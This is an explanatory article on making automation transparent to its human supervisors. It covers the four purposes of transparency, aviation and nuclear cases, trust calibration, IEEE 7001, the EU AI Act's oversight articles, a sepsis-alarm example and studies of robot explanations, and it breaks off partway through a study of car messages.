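# Reasons for making automation transparent: abnormal behaviour, causes of error, reliability and performance limits

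## What transparency of automation means and the four purposes it can serve

Automation transparency is the design principle that people who supervise an automated system should be able to observe its state, reasons, abilities and limits. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed it for cockpits, control rooms and military systems, where a person monitors equipment that does most of the work and must step in when it fails. Researchers in robotics and AI have since adopted it, often under other names such as explainability.

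*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) reprints part of an airline captain's report from February 1987. The aircraft had just levelled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer was feeding all three engines from the number 2 fuel tank, yet the gauge for the number 3 tank was falling. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming off the wing, and the load was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been slowly turning the wheel to correct for the shifting weight, and neither pilot had noticed.

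A crew in that position could usefully ask four different questions about the autopilot.

- Why did it do that? The wheel is turned to the right in level flight, which looks abnormal and needs an explanation.
- Why might it be wrong? An autopilot that holds the wings level corrects a tilt whatever the cause, so it can mask a leak that the crew ought to deal with.
- How often is it right? The crew may want to know how dependably the autopilot keeps the aircraft steady with an uneven load.
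- How near is it to its limits? The wheel can turn only so far, and after that the autopilot has no correction left to make.

The autopilot's performance limit mattered most in a 1985 incident on a China Airlines Boeing 747. The outer right engine slowly lost power, and the autopilot compensated until it reached that limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

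### Automation, operators and two opposite senses of "transparent"

Automation is a machine or program that carries out a function a person once did or could do. This definition is close to one by Parasuraman and Riley that van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) quote in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. It covers an autopilot, a reactor controller and an AI model that only gives advice. Many authors write "agent" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, though the literature uses "agent" and "automation" interchangeably.

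An operator is the person who uses, supervises or can override the automation. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) describes three positions an operator can hold. Operators in the loop control the machine directly. Operators out of the loop have no control over it, or no feedback on how it is being run. Operators on the loop supervise while the automation does the work, and have to step in if it fails. Barshi, a NASA researcher and pilot, considers supervising the tricky position and illustrates it with a coffee maker that someone has to supervise overnight. The machine would need to show which state it was in, and the supervisor would need to know the whole sequence of states to predict the next change and notice if it didn't happen.

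Transparency in the sense of the opening definition is "seeing-into" transparency. Engineers in other fields use the word for nearly the reverse, "seeing-through" transparency, which aims to make the automation disappear from view. In teleoperation, where a person operates a distant robot, designers call a system transparent when fast links and immersive displays let the operator handle the remote scene as if no machine stood in between. Designers of computer networks and mobile communications use the word in a similar way. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), writing about nuclear plants in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found the double meaning troublesome and proposed calling the seeing-into kind "apparency", a word coined by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. Van de Merwe and colleagues mention the term but, like most authors, keep "transparency".

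There is a reasonable case for hiding automation if it is fail-safe, because running it invisibly in the background leaves the operator free for other work. Skraaning and colleagues apply the distinction between hidden and visible automation to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which involved MCAS, a function that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. They cite e-mails between its developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers deliberately chose the "seeing-through" design, which hides the automation. When a function can fail in a way that only the pilot can correct, hiding it takes away the information the pilot needs to correct it.

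### Norman's argument: the fault is missing feedback

Norman presented his paper at a Royal Society meeting in 1989, and the society published it in 1990. He thought the many accidents that critics then blamed on "overautomation" came from automation of intermediate intelligence. In his account, this automation could take over from people in normal conditions, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep up the continual exchange that human colleagues have with one another. He wanted designers to make it either more intelligent or less.

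He argued the point with a thought experiment in which a captain hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both are a kind of automation. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably mention it and ask what was happening, so the crew would start looking for the cause much earlier than with the autopilot.

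Norman's other evidence is an accident that did not involve automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer had made nearly all the required callouts and the captain had not answered. Because this captain rarely answered, the first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated and possibly dead. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains feigned a subtle incapacitation during the approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Since missing feedback could cause the same problem without automation, Norman concluded that the lack of continual feedback was the real fault.

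The crews in Norman's cases technically had the information. Autopilots move the same controls that pilots use, so anyone in the cockpit could have watched the wheel turn, but nothing drew the crews' attention to it. Norman did not think more alarms would help, because alarms that sound at a single threshold are unreliable and cockpits already had too many alarms. He called for continual feedback in a natural form, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it.

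The evidence is only suggestive. Norman chose three incidents in which somebody missed something, and added an imagined conversation. These examples show that silent compensation can hide a fault, but not how often an autopilot that reported more would have prevented the accident, or how many reports a crew would tolerate before ignoring them. Still, Barshi made much the same complaint in 2024, borrowing Dekker and Woods's description of some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". Barshi argued that designers cannot prevent every error, so they should at least eliminate the silence. Norman restated his point in a later essay on self-driving cars, warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent.

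### Lee and See: showing what trust should rest on

Norman explained why operators need feedback but not what it should contain. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, approached that question through trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the automation's advice or leaving it in charge. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system and still not use it because there isn't enough time to switch it on or because the effort outweighs the benefit.

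Lee and See were concerned with calibration, the fit between trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it tends to produce misuse, which is relying on automation when it is wrong. In their example, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, and it tends to produce disuse, which is rejecting automation when it is right. Operators in some paper mills, for example, refused automated controllers that could have helped them.

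Lee and See say trust should rest on information about the automation's purpose, its process (how it works) and its performance. Van de Merwe and colleagues summarise the advice for designers as showing past performance, revealing the process and its intermediate results simply enough to follow, and relating the system's purpose and range of application to the user's goals. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) present similar advice as a way "to increase trust". Lee and See's standard is instead calibrated trust, which a display fails to meet if it raises trust in a poor system.

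### The SAT model's three levels

The most widely used scheme for deciding what to display is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2014 for military operators working with computer agents. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. SAT turns those three steps into three levels of information about the agent:

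1. its goals and current actions;
2. the reasoning behind them;
3. the outcomes it projects.

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment with an autonomous member of an infantry squad. The display showed the agent's current resources at level 1, its priorities in following the squad at level 2 and the consequences for its future resources at level 3, along with the uncertainty in these figures. Eight of the 17 experiments in their review built on SAT. The model has also influenced work outside the military. *Designing Transparent AI*, a Microsoft presentation by Sethumadhavan and Levulis, takes its definition of transparency from Chen and colleagues.

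Skraaning and colleagues object that the model's contents are ambiguous and point out that researchers have implemented it inconsistently, sometimes encoding at one level information that the model assigns to another. If two displays are both described as showing level 2 but contain different things, a designer can learn little about one from an experiment on the other. SAT is also hard to use when designing for a particular decision, because it sorts information by the step of understanding it supports, and a single level can serve several purposes. For example, an operator might use a forecast of future resources to understand why the agent has just changed course, or to see that the agent is about to run out of them.

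### Four outcomes of taking or refusing advice

Trust is hard to observe, but researchers can count how often operators accept or reject advice when it is correct and when it is incorrect.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Hit | Wrong rejection (disuse) |
| Advice is incorrect | Wrong acceptance (misuse) | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of incorrect advice that the operator rejects. For automation that acts by itself, accepting means leaving it in control and rejecting means taking over.

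Both rates are necessary, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are correct. An operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate, a correct rejection rate of zero and 80 good decisions. A second operator learns that the system is right 80% of the time and accepts 80% of its advice at random. This operator makes 68 good decisions (64 hits and 4 correct rejections), fewer than the first, even though their trust appears well calibrated. A third operator can recognise some of the errors, accepts 72 of the 80 correct pieces and rejects 15 of the 20 incorrect ones, making 87 good decisions.

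The third operator has greater sensitivity, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. Response bias is the operator's tendency to agree with advice whether or not it is correct. A persuasive display can easily increase this bias without improving sensitivity. Operators then accept more good advice and more bad advice, and a designer who looks only at the higher hit rate will think the display a success. Lee and See make a related distinction between calibration and resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in the automation's capability.

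### One word, several purposes

Researchers who want automation to be transparent have often meant different things by the term. In *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016) complained that work on transparency had so far been limited to explaining abnormal behaviour, reporting reliability and attempting to define a system's "analytic foundations". They wanted a broader, always-on mechanism that reports a robot's behaviour, reliability, senses and goals. They also discuss a British set of principles for robotics in which transparency means making it plain to vulnerable users that a robot is a machine. This is meant to prevent deception and has little to do with supervising the robot.

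Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had already traced the narrower definitions to particular studies. Kim and Hinds (2006) treated transparency as understanding why a robot behaved unexpectedly; Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), as knowing how reliable a system is; and Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), as knowing its tendency to err in a given context. Lyons also connects the "analytic foundations" with causes of error through the example of a rescue robot that combines satellite images with data from ground sensors to locate emergencies. If an operator knows this and learns that someone has compromised the ground sensors, the operator has a specific reason to doubt the robot's conclusions and can take over its navigation.

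The boundaries between these definitions are not firm. Lyons describes the information in the Dzindolet study first as an explanation of why the system failed, and shortly afterwards as information about its reliability. Four years later, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, grouped Kim and Hinds with Dzindolet and colleagues under explanations of why a system may fail, and treated reliability separately. Theodorou and colleagues give reliability and unexpected behaviour separate headings but print almost the same text under both, presumably an editing error.

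Performance limits have had the least attention as a separate purpose, though the idea appears under other names. Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, suggest that information about a tool's limitations helps people work out the "boundary conditions" under which it is more or less capable. The Air Force's ground collision avoidance system, which takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground, comes close to displaying such a boundary. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move together as the aircraft nears the point at which the system will engage. The chevrons show how close the system is to intervening, but a pilot could read them without learning when it would be unable to save the aircraft.

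None of these works lists all four purposes. The list groups the literature by the question an operator needs answered, and a single message can fall under more than one purpose. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach instead distinguish types of information, such as what a technology is doing, how it gets its results and why. Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2 transparency* divides the subject by audience, because an accident investigator needs data logs, while the user of a care robot needs an understandable answer to a question.

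Ordering by question helps separate quantities that are easy to confuse. Reliability is the automation's record, the proportion of cases in which it is correct under stated conditions. Confidence information is the automation's own estimate of the chance that it is correct in a particular case, and that estimate can be wrong. A performance limit is the boundary of the conditions and demands within which the automation can do its task. The margin is the distance from the present state to that boundary, measured in a physical unit, in time or as a share of capacity. An autopilot with an excellent record may still have almost no margin left, as happened on the China Airlines 747.

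## Choosing which purpose a display has to serve

The China Airlines crew could have known their autopilot's record thoroughly and still not have noticed that it was reaching the limit of the correction it could apply. A designer can avoid showing the wrong information by starting from what the operator might do next and working back to the information needed for it. The committee that drafted IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency, sometimes found it difficult to foresee what people would want transparency for, as Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) admit in *IEEE P7001*. Without that starting point, the committee struggled to decide what to require or how to measure compliance.

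### A procedure in five steps

1. List the decisions the operator can take. Usually these are to accept the output, check it, override it, take over the task, or report the system to someone who can repair or withdraw it.
2. For each decision, write down the question the operator has to answer first.
3. Assign that question to one of the four purposes: abnormal behaviour, causes of error, reliability or performance limits.
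4. Note how long the operator has, in seconds, minutes or days.
5. Choose the place for the answer: a live display, a screen the operator can call up on request, training, a manual or a log.

The decisions operators make depend on how much the automation does. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) divides automation in nuclear plants into five levels. Under "operation by consent", the automation acts only when operators direct it to, so they mostly accept or refuse its proposed actions. Under "autonomous operation", it performs every task, and operators can only monitor it and step in as a backup, where that is feasible and permitted. Reasons for each proposed action would help operators more under operation by consent than under autonomous operation, where they mainly need to know when to step in.

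The questions in step 2 tend to be too broad. For example, "Can I trust it?" covers all four purposes. One way to narrow a question is to write down two possible answers and see whether the operator would act differently on them. If a nurse would call a doctor whether an alarm had been right 30% or 60% of the time, the alarm's record doesn't affect the nurse's decision, though it may well matter to the manager who decides whether to keep the alarm.

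Step 4 involves how much time the situation allows and how much the operator needs. FAA's *Automation*, a chapter in the US aviation regulator's 2003 human factors design standard, gives rough response times for critical functions. A user watching only a critical function can respond to a malfunction within one second, while a user busy with another task takes several seconds, during which the system can fail. An explanation that takes half a minute to read is too slow for either user.

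Where to put information depends mostly on how fast it changes and how soon the operator needs it. A margin that shrinks by the second belongs on a live display. A reliability figure that changes a few times a year can go into training, where the FAA wants users to learn how dependable the automation is under specific conditions. An explanation of one odd decision can often appear only when the operator presses a button, and an investigator with weeks to work needs a log. The FAA chapter also allows leaving out information the user doesn't need, which is worth considering because each item on a live display draws attention away from the others.

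A live display also helps only if somebody is looking at it. Laboratory studies have found that people can become complacent after as little as 20 minutes of pure monitoring, so the FAA chapter advises against longer stretches. Urgent information therefore needs a signal that will interrupt someone who has stopped looking.

### A worked example: a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can worsen within hours. A hypothetical hospital alarm calculates a sepsis risk score from each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse when the score crosses a threshold. The nurse can call a doctor in response, check the data behind the alarm, dismiss it, go back to screening the patient by hand, or report the alarm as faulty. The details in the table are invented.

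| Purpose | Question | Decision served | Information needed | Time available | If another purpose's information is given instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | Why did the alarm sound for a patient who looks well? | Where to look first, or whether to report a fault | The readings that raised the score, and when they changed | Minutes | The alarm's overall record gives the nurse no idea where to look, and a falling blood pressure goes unexamined |
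| Causes of error | What could have misled the alarm about this patient? | Whether to check a reading before acting | Missing or implausible readings; drugs that alter the heart rate | Minutes | A list of the readings behind the score makes an alarm based on a typing error look well founded |
| Reliability | How often is the alarm right on this ward? | Whether an alarm alone justifies calling a doctor | False alarms and missed cases, counted on this ward | Weeks, when the ward sets its policy | Explanations of a few memorable alarms lead staff to judge all alarms by those few |
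| Performance limits | Can the alarm still assess this patient? | Whether to take over and screen by hand | Age of the latest blood results, against the oldest the model can use | Up to a few hours | A good overall record encourages staff to rely on a score that no longer means anything |

Explaining an alarm and warning that it may be wrong are different purposes, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose someone types a heart rate of 180 instead of 80. An alarm sounds, and the screen lists "heart rate 180" as the main reason. This explanation is accurate, but it makes the false alarm more convincing. If the screen also showed that the reading ten minutes earlier was 78, a nurse would have reason to take the pulse again.

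An alarm can also mislead by staying silent. If a patient's last blood test is a day old, the score may be low only because the model has received no new data. Nothing prompts the nurse to ask about this, so a page available on request would go unread. A warning that the data is old has to appear automatically beside the patient's name.

Staff training can include the alarm's reliability record. This should be the record for that ward rather than a single figure for the product because, as O'Hara and colleagues point out, reliability can differ between contexts of use. They also separate an alarm's misses from its false positives, and the nurse needs both figures, the false-positive figure when the alarm sounds and the miss figure when it doesn't.

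### How the audience changes the answer

A certifier has to judge whether the same alarm is safe enough for hospitals to use. After a death, an investigator has to establish whether the alarm sounded, what triggered it and what the nurse could see. Winfield had made this distinction between groups in the Robohub post, where he noted that a patient would not be expected to follow an AI system's reasons for recommending a treatment as fully as the doctor does.

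The draft standard P7001 turned the idea into requirements for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE (2022) published the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, in March of that year. Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) up to 5. Winfield and colleagues print shortened versions of two scales from the draft, as they apply to robots.

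| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
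| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | The reasons for those decisions, also logged |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. For users, a designer may offer the simulation in place of the manual, because the users' levels are not cumulative. The difference between recording a decision and recording its reasons has already mattered in investigations of driverless cars. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes cars whose simple event recorders gave investigators evidence of what had gone wrong but not why.

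An assessor tests a level by checking whether the feature is demonstrably present. This makes the standard practical to apply, but it does not show whether anyone understands the answers or makes better decisions with them. A system can also comply by reaching only level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want the levels reported for each group.

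The users' scale serves the four purposes unevenly. The draft defines transparency as passing on honest information about the causes of an action or decision, in a form that makes sense to the recipient. This definition suits explaining abnormal behaviour. But none of the four levels for users requires a reliability figure or a margin, and a "what would you do if...?" function reveals a limit only if the user thinks to ask about it. Evidence of performance goes mainly to the certifiers, as records of how the manufacturer tested the system.

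One of the published case studies concerns nextVac, a fictional maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. Before designing the new robot, the company sets the transparency it needs for each group:

- Users get levels 1 and 2, a manual and an interactive guide. The robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds, so the company sees no need for it to answer questions.
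- The public also gets levels 1 and 2. The robot must be recognisable as a machine, show where its sensors are and come with public information about the data it stores.
- Certifiers get level 3, which adds a simulation of the robot to the safety documents.
- Investigators get level 3, a log that includes high-level decisions. The company leaves out the reasons because the robot does not learn and has little to decide.
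- Lawyers and expert witnesses get level 4, with full audit trails of the company's quality and ethics procedures.

Winfield and colleagues point out the value of having to justify leaving out the higher levels, as nextVac does. The same reasoning leads to a different choice for the sepsis alarm. A nurse can walk round the cleaning robot if it stops in a corridor, but an alarm about a patient who looks well sends the nurse looking for a problem. The alarm's users would therefore need at least level 3 on this scale, plus the reliability and margin information that the scale omits.

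### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these choices into legal duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. For the sepsis alarm, these might be a software company and a hospital. The European Commission's *Article 13* page covers what the provider must tell the deployer, mostly in the instructions for use, and its *Article 14* page covers what the people who oversee the system must be able to do. These requirements fit the four purposes fairly well, although the Act does not use those categories itself.

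- On abnormal behaviour, Article 14 requires that overseers can detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. Article 13 adds, where applicable, a description of what the system can provide to help explain its output.
- On causes of error, the instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. They must also describe circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
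- On reliability, the instructions must state the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, with the metrics behind it. When appropriate, they must also give performance for specific groups of people.
- On performance limits, the instructions must set out the system's limitations, and Article 14 requires that overseers can properly understand them. Neither article mentions a live indication of how close the system is to a limit.

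A provider could meet the requirement on accuracy by writing in the instructions that the alarm performs worse when blood results are old, but a nurse on the night shift might never read them. Article 14 is meant to get this information to the nurse, but it leaves the means open. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* mentions dashboard warnings for monitoring, and built-in features, instructions or staff training for keeping overseers informed. Neither article sets a deadline for delivering the information, so the provider and the hospital have to work out steps 4 and 5 themselves.

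Article 14 is more specific about the decisions overseers must be able to make: leaving the system unused, disregarding or reversing its output, and halting it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

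These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment and credit assessment as examples of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second. A sepsis alarm regulated as a high-risk medical device would therefore come under the 2028 date.

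The delay gives standards bodies time to catch up. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers that follow the official standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. Legal 500 also describes an exemption that could matter more to hospitals. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. A private hospital could install an alarm in 2027 and run it for years outside Articles 13 and 14.

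The Act also contains "transparency obligations" that have applied since 2 August 2026. These cover telling people they are dealing with an AI system and marking synthetic content, so they do little to help someone supervising an alarm.

### Guidance for control rooms and aviation

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, last revised in 2020, to review the displays and controls of nuclear plants. The guidelines have a section on automation, but their criteria are not requirements, and reviewers may accept a design that departs from them.

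O'Hara and colleagues developed guidance of this kind for the regulator, and one of their examples closely resembles Norman's fuel leak. Automation keeps the water in a leaking tank at a set level. As long as it can pump in enough water, the level holds and the operators may not know that anything is wrong. Once the level drops, they have to find out quickly whether the automation or the tank has failed. The guideline therefore calls for a display that shows the automation together with the parts of the plant it acts on. A display of the remaining pumping capacity could alert the operators before the level begins to drop.

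They acknowledge that many of the studies they reviewed had students doing fairly simple tasks on desktop computers, which is very different from trained crews working in a control room. They found that information about reliability helps operators decide when to use automation, but considered it hard to say how designers should measure or present reliability, especially for systems that assess a situation or plan a response.

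The FAA chapter comes closest to specifying where and when each purpose should be served. It requires automation failures to be unmistakably obvious to the user. For causes of error, it recommends giving users a way to check the setup and the input data. In the chapter's example, software that predicts conflicts between aircraft combines two kinds of radar, so a bad prediction could come from either radar or from the software itself. The chapter leaves reliability to training.

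When automation is approaching failure or its performance is declining, the chapter recommends a warning timed by an estimate of how long the user needs to adjust to the extra work. According to the chapter, advance warning is sometimes impossible, and the time a user needs may be unknown. In those cases a live display is not enough, and users have to learn beforehand when the automation is likely to become unreliable.

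## Explaining abnormal behaviour

Behaviour looks abnormal when it differs from what the operator expects. This can happen because the machine has gone wrong or because the operator is missing a fact, and the right response depends on the cause. In the fuel leak Norman describes, the cocked control wheel could have meant a broken autopilot, but the autopilot was working.

### Three causes that can look the same

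| Cause | What the operator needs to learn | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the automation | Which part has failed and what still works | Take over, then repair or report it |
| A correct response to something the operator has not noticed | What the automation is responding to, and where to look | Deal with that condition, usually with the automation still running |
| A mode or goal the operator did not know was active | Which mode or goal is active, and what changed it | Accept it or select another |

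*Breaching the Future* (Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues, 2019) describes a smart home whose windows open automatically to regulate the temperature. The system does not show the resident, Donald, which readings it acts on, so the windows seem to him to open at random. Nilsson and colleagues invented Donald to provoke discussion among 32 potential users, but his problem is realistic. He might reasonably call someone to repair a working window motor. A short note giving the indoor temperature would make the call unnecessary.

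A hidden goal can have the same effect. Lyons imagines a rescue robot hovering over one spot for a long time. An operator who thinks the robot is returning to base will suspect a malfunction, while one who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will see nothing odd.

Pilots use the term "mode confusion" for the equivalent problem, in which the crew believes the automation is in one mode while another is active. In July 2013 the pilot flying an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 into San Francisco expected the autothrottle, which controls engine power, to maintain the aircraft's speed. He had selected a mode meant for changing altitude and then pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode in which it no longer controlled speed. Nothing in the autothrottle had broken, so a message confirming that it was working would not have alerted the crew to this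 change. The aircraft slowed far below its target speed and hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in its 2014 report, included the unintended loss of automatic speed control in the probable cause. It also found that Boeing's documentation and the airline's training had described these systems inadequately.

Operators may lean towards the wrong diagnosis even with good information. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute behaviour to the character of whoever acted and underrate the circumstances. Muir argued in 1987 that people also blame a machine for unpredictable behaviour that its surroundings caused. According to another study in the review, the bias can persist even when people have equally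 clear information about the behaviour and the situation. An explanation that points to an outside condition should therefore let the operator check that condition directly, for example by naming the tank to look at.

### From surprise to action

Suppose a hospital robot taking medicines to a ward stops halfway down a corridor. A useful explanation of the stop takes five steps, and each can go wrong separately.

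1. **Detect that someone's expectations were broken.** The robot has no direct access to what a nurse expects. Its designers can list events that usually surprise people, such as stopping short of a destination, changing mode without a command or using unusual effort to hold steady. They can also give people a button to press when they are confused.
2. **Identify the cause.** The robot may have a flat battery, a trolley in its way or a standing order to keep out of the ward during a fire drill. If its diagnostic software cannot tell these apart, the display should show the cause as unknown, because a confident guess could send the nurse to the wrong place.
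3. **Choose the contrast.** People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. "Why did it stop?" can mean "why did it stop and not carry on?", and the answer is the trolley. It can also mean "why did it stop and not go round?", and then the answer is that the gap is too narrow. The first answer only irritates a nurse who can see the trolley.
4. **Say what to do.** "Move the trolley" is more useful than a description of the robot's route planner. If no action is necessary, saying so spares the nurse the search for one.
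5. **Keep a record.** The next shift and the technician need to know that the robot stopped, what it reported and what someone did about it.

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) examines what an explanation must contain for people without technical training to help a robot that has failed. The robot's task was to pick up objects in a home and put them elsewhere. The researchers wrote explanations containing different kinds of information and measured whether people could identify both the failure and a solution.

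The best explanations described both the robot's surroundings when it failed and the steps it had already completed. Suppose a robot fails to pick up a cup. From the explanation "Found the cup and moved to the table, but the cup is out of reach", the user can rule out a problem with the camera or the wheels and try pushing the cup closer. "Could not pick up the cup" would only repeat what the user can see. Including the completed steps was particularly important for internal errors, which leave no visible trace in the surroundings.

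This is better evidence than a survey of whether people liked an explanation, because it measures something they need in order to act. But recognising a solution is easier than carrying it out under time pressure on a real machine. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their best explanations do not help every non-expert, and suggest tailoring them to individual users. They then trained a model to generate such explanations automatically, and found that it could cope with a range of failures but still needed to generalise better. A designer who uses such a generator has to test the diagnosis as well as the wording, since a fluent account of the wrong failure would mislead users.

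### Who gets the blame

People who don't know why a machine did something often decide that somebody caused it. Hsiung and colleagues recount a field observation of an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital, where nurses blamed their co-workers for disturbing the robot when it behaved inexplicably. Such mistakes damage working relationships and leave the actual cause unexamined.

In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) started from observations of a hospital delivery robot, then ran a two-by-two experiment that varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. They measured how participants assigned credit and blame. When the robot was more autonomous, participants gave it more of both and gave themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained itself, they blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot less. Explanations reduced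 blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

In their abstract, Kim and Hinds attribute the extra blame on the robot to its autonomy, and the reduced blame on colleagues to explanation. Lyons later summarised the experiment as showing that transparency led people to blame the robot more, which the abstract does not report. The difference matters to manufacturers because, on Kim and Hinds's account, explanations may reduce blame on the people working beside a robot without increasing blame on the robot.

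The evidence is less clear on whether autonomy always draws blame. *Who is responsible?* (2025) contrasts two earlier findings. In one study, participants attributed more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency, whether these were people, computers or robots. Furlough and colleagues found the reverse. Their participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as environmental factors, and an autonomous one almost as much as the human involved.

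Surprise does not always damage trust. Hsiung and colleagues had 55 people carry a weighted box along a fixed path with a partner, and arranged a surprising event for some of them. All the tasks ended badly. The surprised participants trusted their partners more, and spread the blame among themselves, their partners and the event. The others tended to blame themselves. The partners were human, so the result may not hold for robots, but it suggests that an unexpected event both partners can see affects trust differently from one that only the robot's sensors detect.

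Blame is a poor measure of whether an explanation worked, because an operator can stop blaming a colleague and still not know how to get the robot moving. Studies of blame are most useful when they also record what participants believed the cause was.

### Explaining automatically or on request

The "why did you just do that?" function in the IEEE standard gives an explanation only when the user asks for one. This lets the user choose what the behaviour is contrasted with, but people who have not noticed anything odd get no explanation. An automatic explanation informs them too, but it also interrupts people who did not need it.

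A display of the robot's plan is the fullest automatic explanation. Theodorou and colleagues proposed a diagram of the plan in which each element blinks when the robot's software calls it. A developer could select an element and trace it back through earlier ones to the sensor reading that triggered it. They expected sound alone to work poorly, because such software may call thousands of plan elements a minute. They warned that showing everything to everyone would overload users, and suggested that non-specialists see only the upper levels of the plan. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection*, the later journal version of their paper, describes an editor for viewing and debugging a plan as it runs.

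In *Improving robot transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested a simple real-time display of this kind on people who knew nothing about the robot. The display substantially improved understanding of the robot's behaviour, both among people who watched a video online and among those who watched the robot itself. In one condition, people who understood more were also more likely to believe that the robot was "thinking", which the researchers had not expected. A designer who wants users to see a robot as a machine may therefore have to check separately whether they do.

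In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its choices of behaviour aloud, an approach the earlier paper had doubted. Observers understood the robot significantly better, by about as much as with the visual display. Speech could suit places where people cannot look at a screen, though constant speech might be less welcome in a hospital ward than in a laboratory.

Observers in these experiments only had to watch the robot and understand what it was doing. A supervisor with other work needs something more like a well-timed interruption. One workable compromise is for the system to give a short automatic cue when the robot does something on the list of surprising events, and to show the plan behind the action on request. If the system stores the plan data, investigators can also use it afterwards.

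The timing of an explanation also matters. Newman, in *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, describes a University of Michigan study that put drivers in a simulator with a talking autonomous vehicle. Lionel Robert, an associate professor at the university, told DBusiness, in *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*, that explanations promoted trust only if they came before the car acted. This favours automatic messages over answers on request, at least for planned actions such as a detour round an accident. It cannot be a general rule, because a car cannot announce a fault that its software has not detected.

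### "How" and "why" messages in a car

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared the content of such advance messages. They recruited 64 students aged 18 to 27 and had them drive a simulated 12-kilometre course for about half an hour. The students steered and drove normally, but the car braked by itself when debris or a jaywalking pedestrian appeared. A voice alerted them about a second before. Each student had one of four versions:

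- no message;
- a "how" message, "Car is braking";
- a "why" message, "Obstacle ahead";
- both, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

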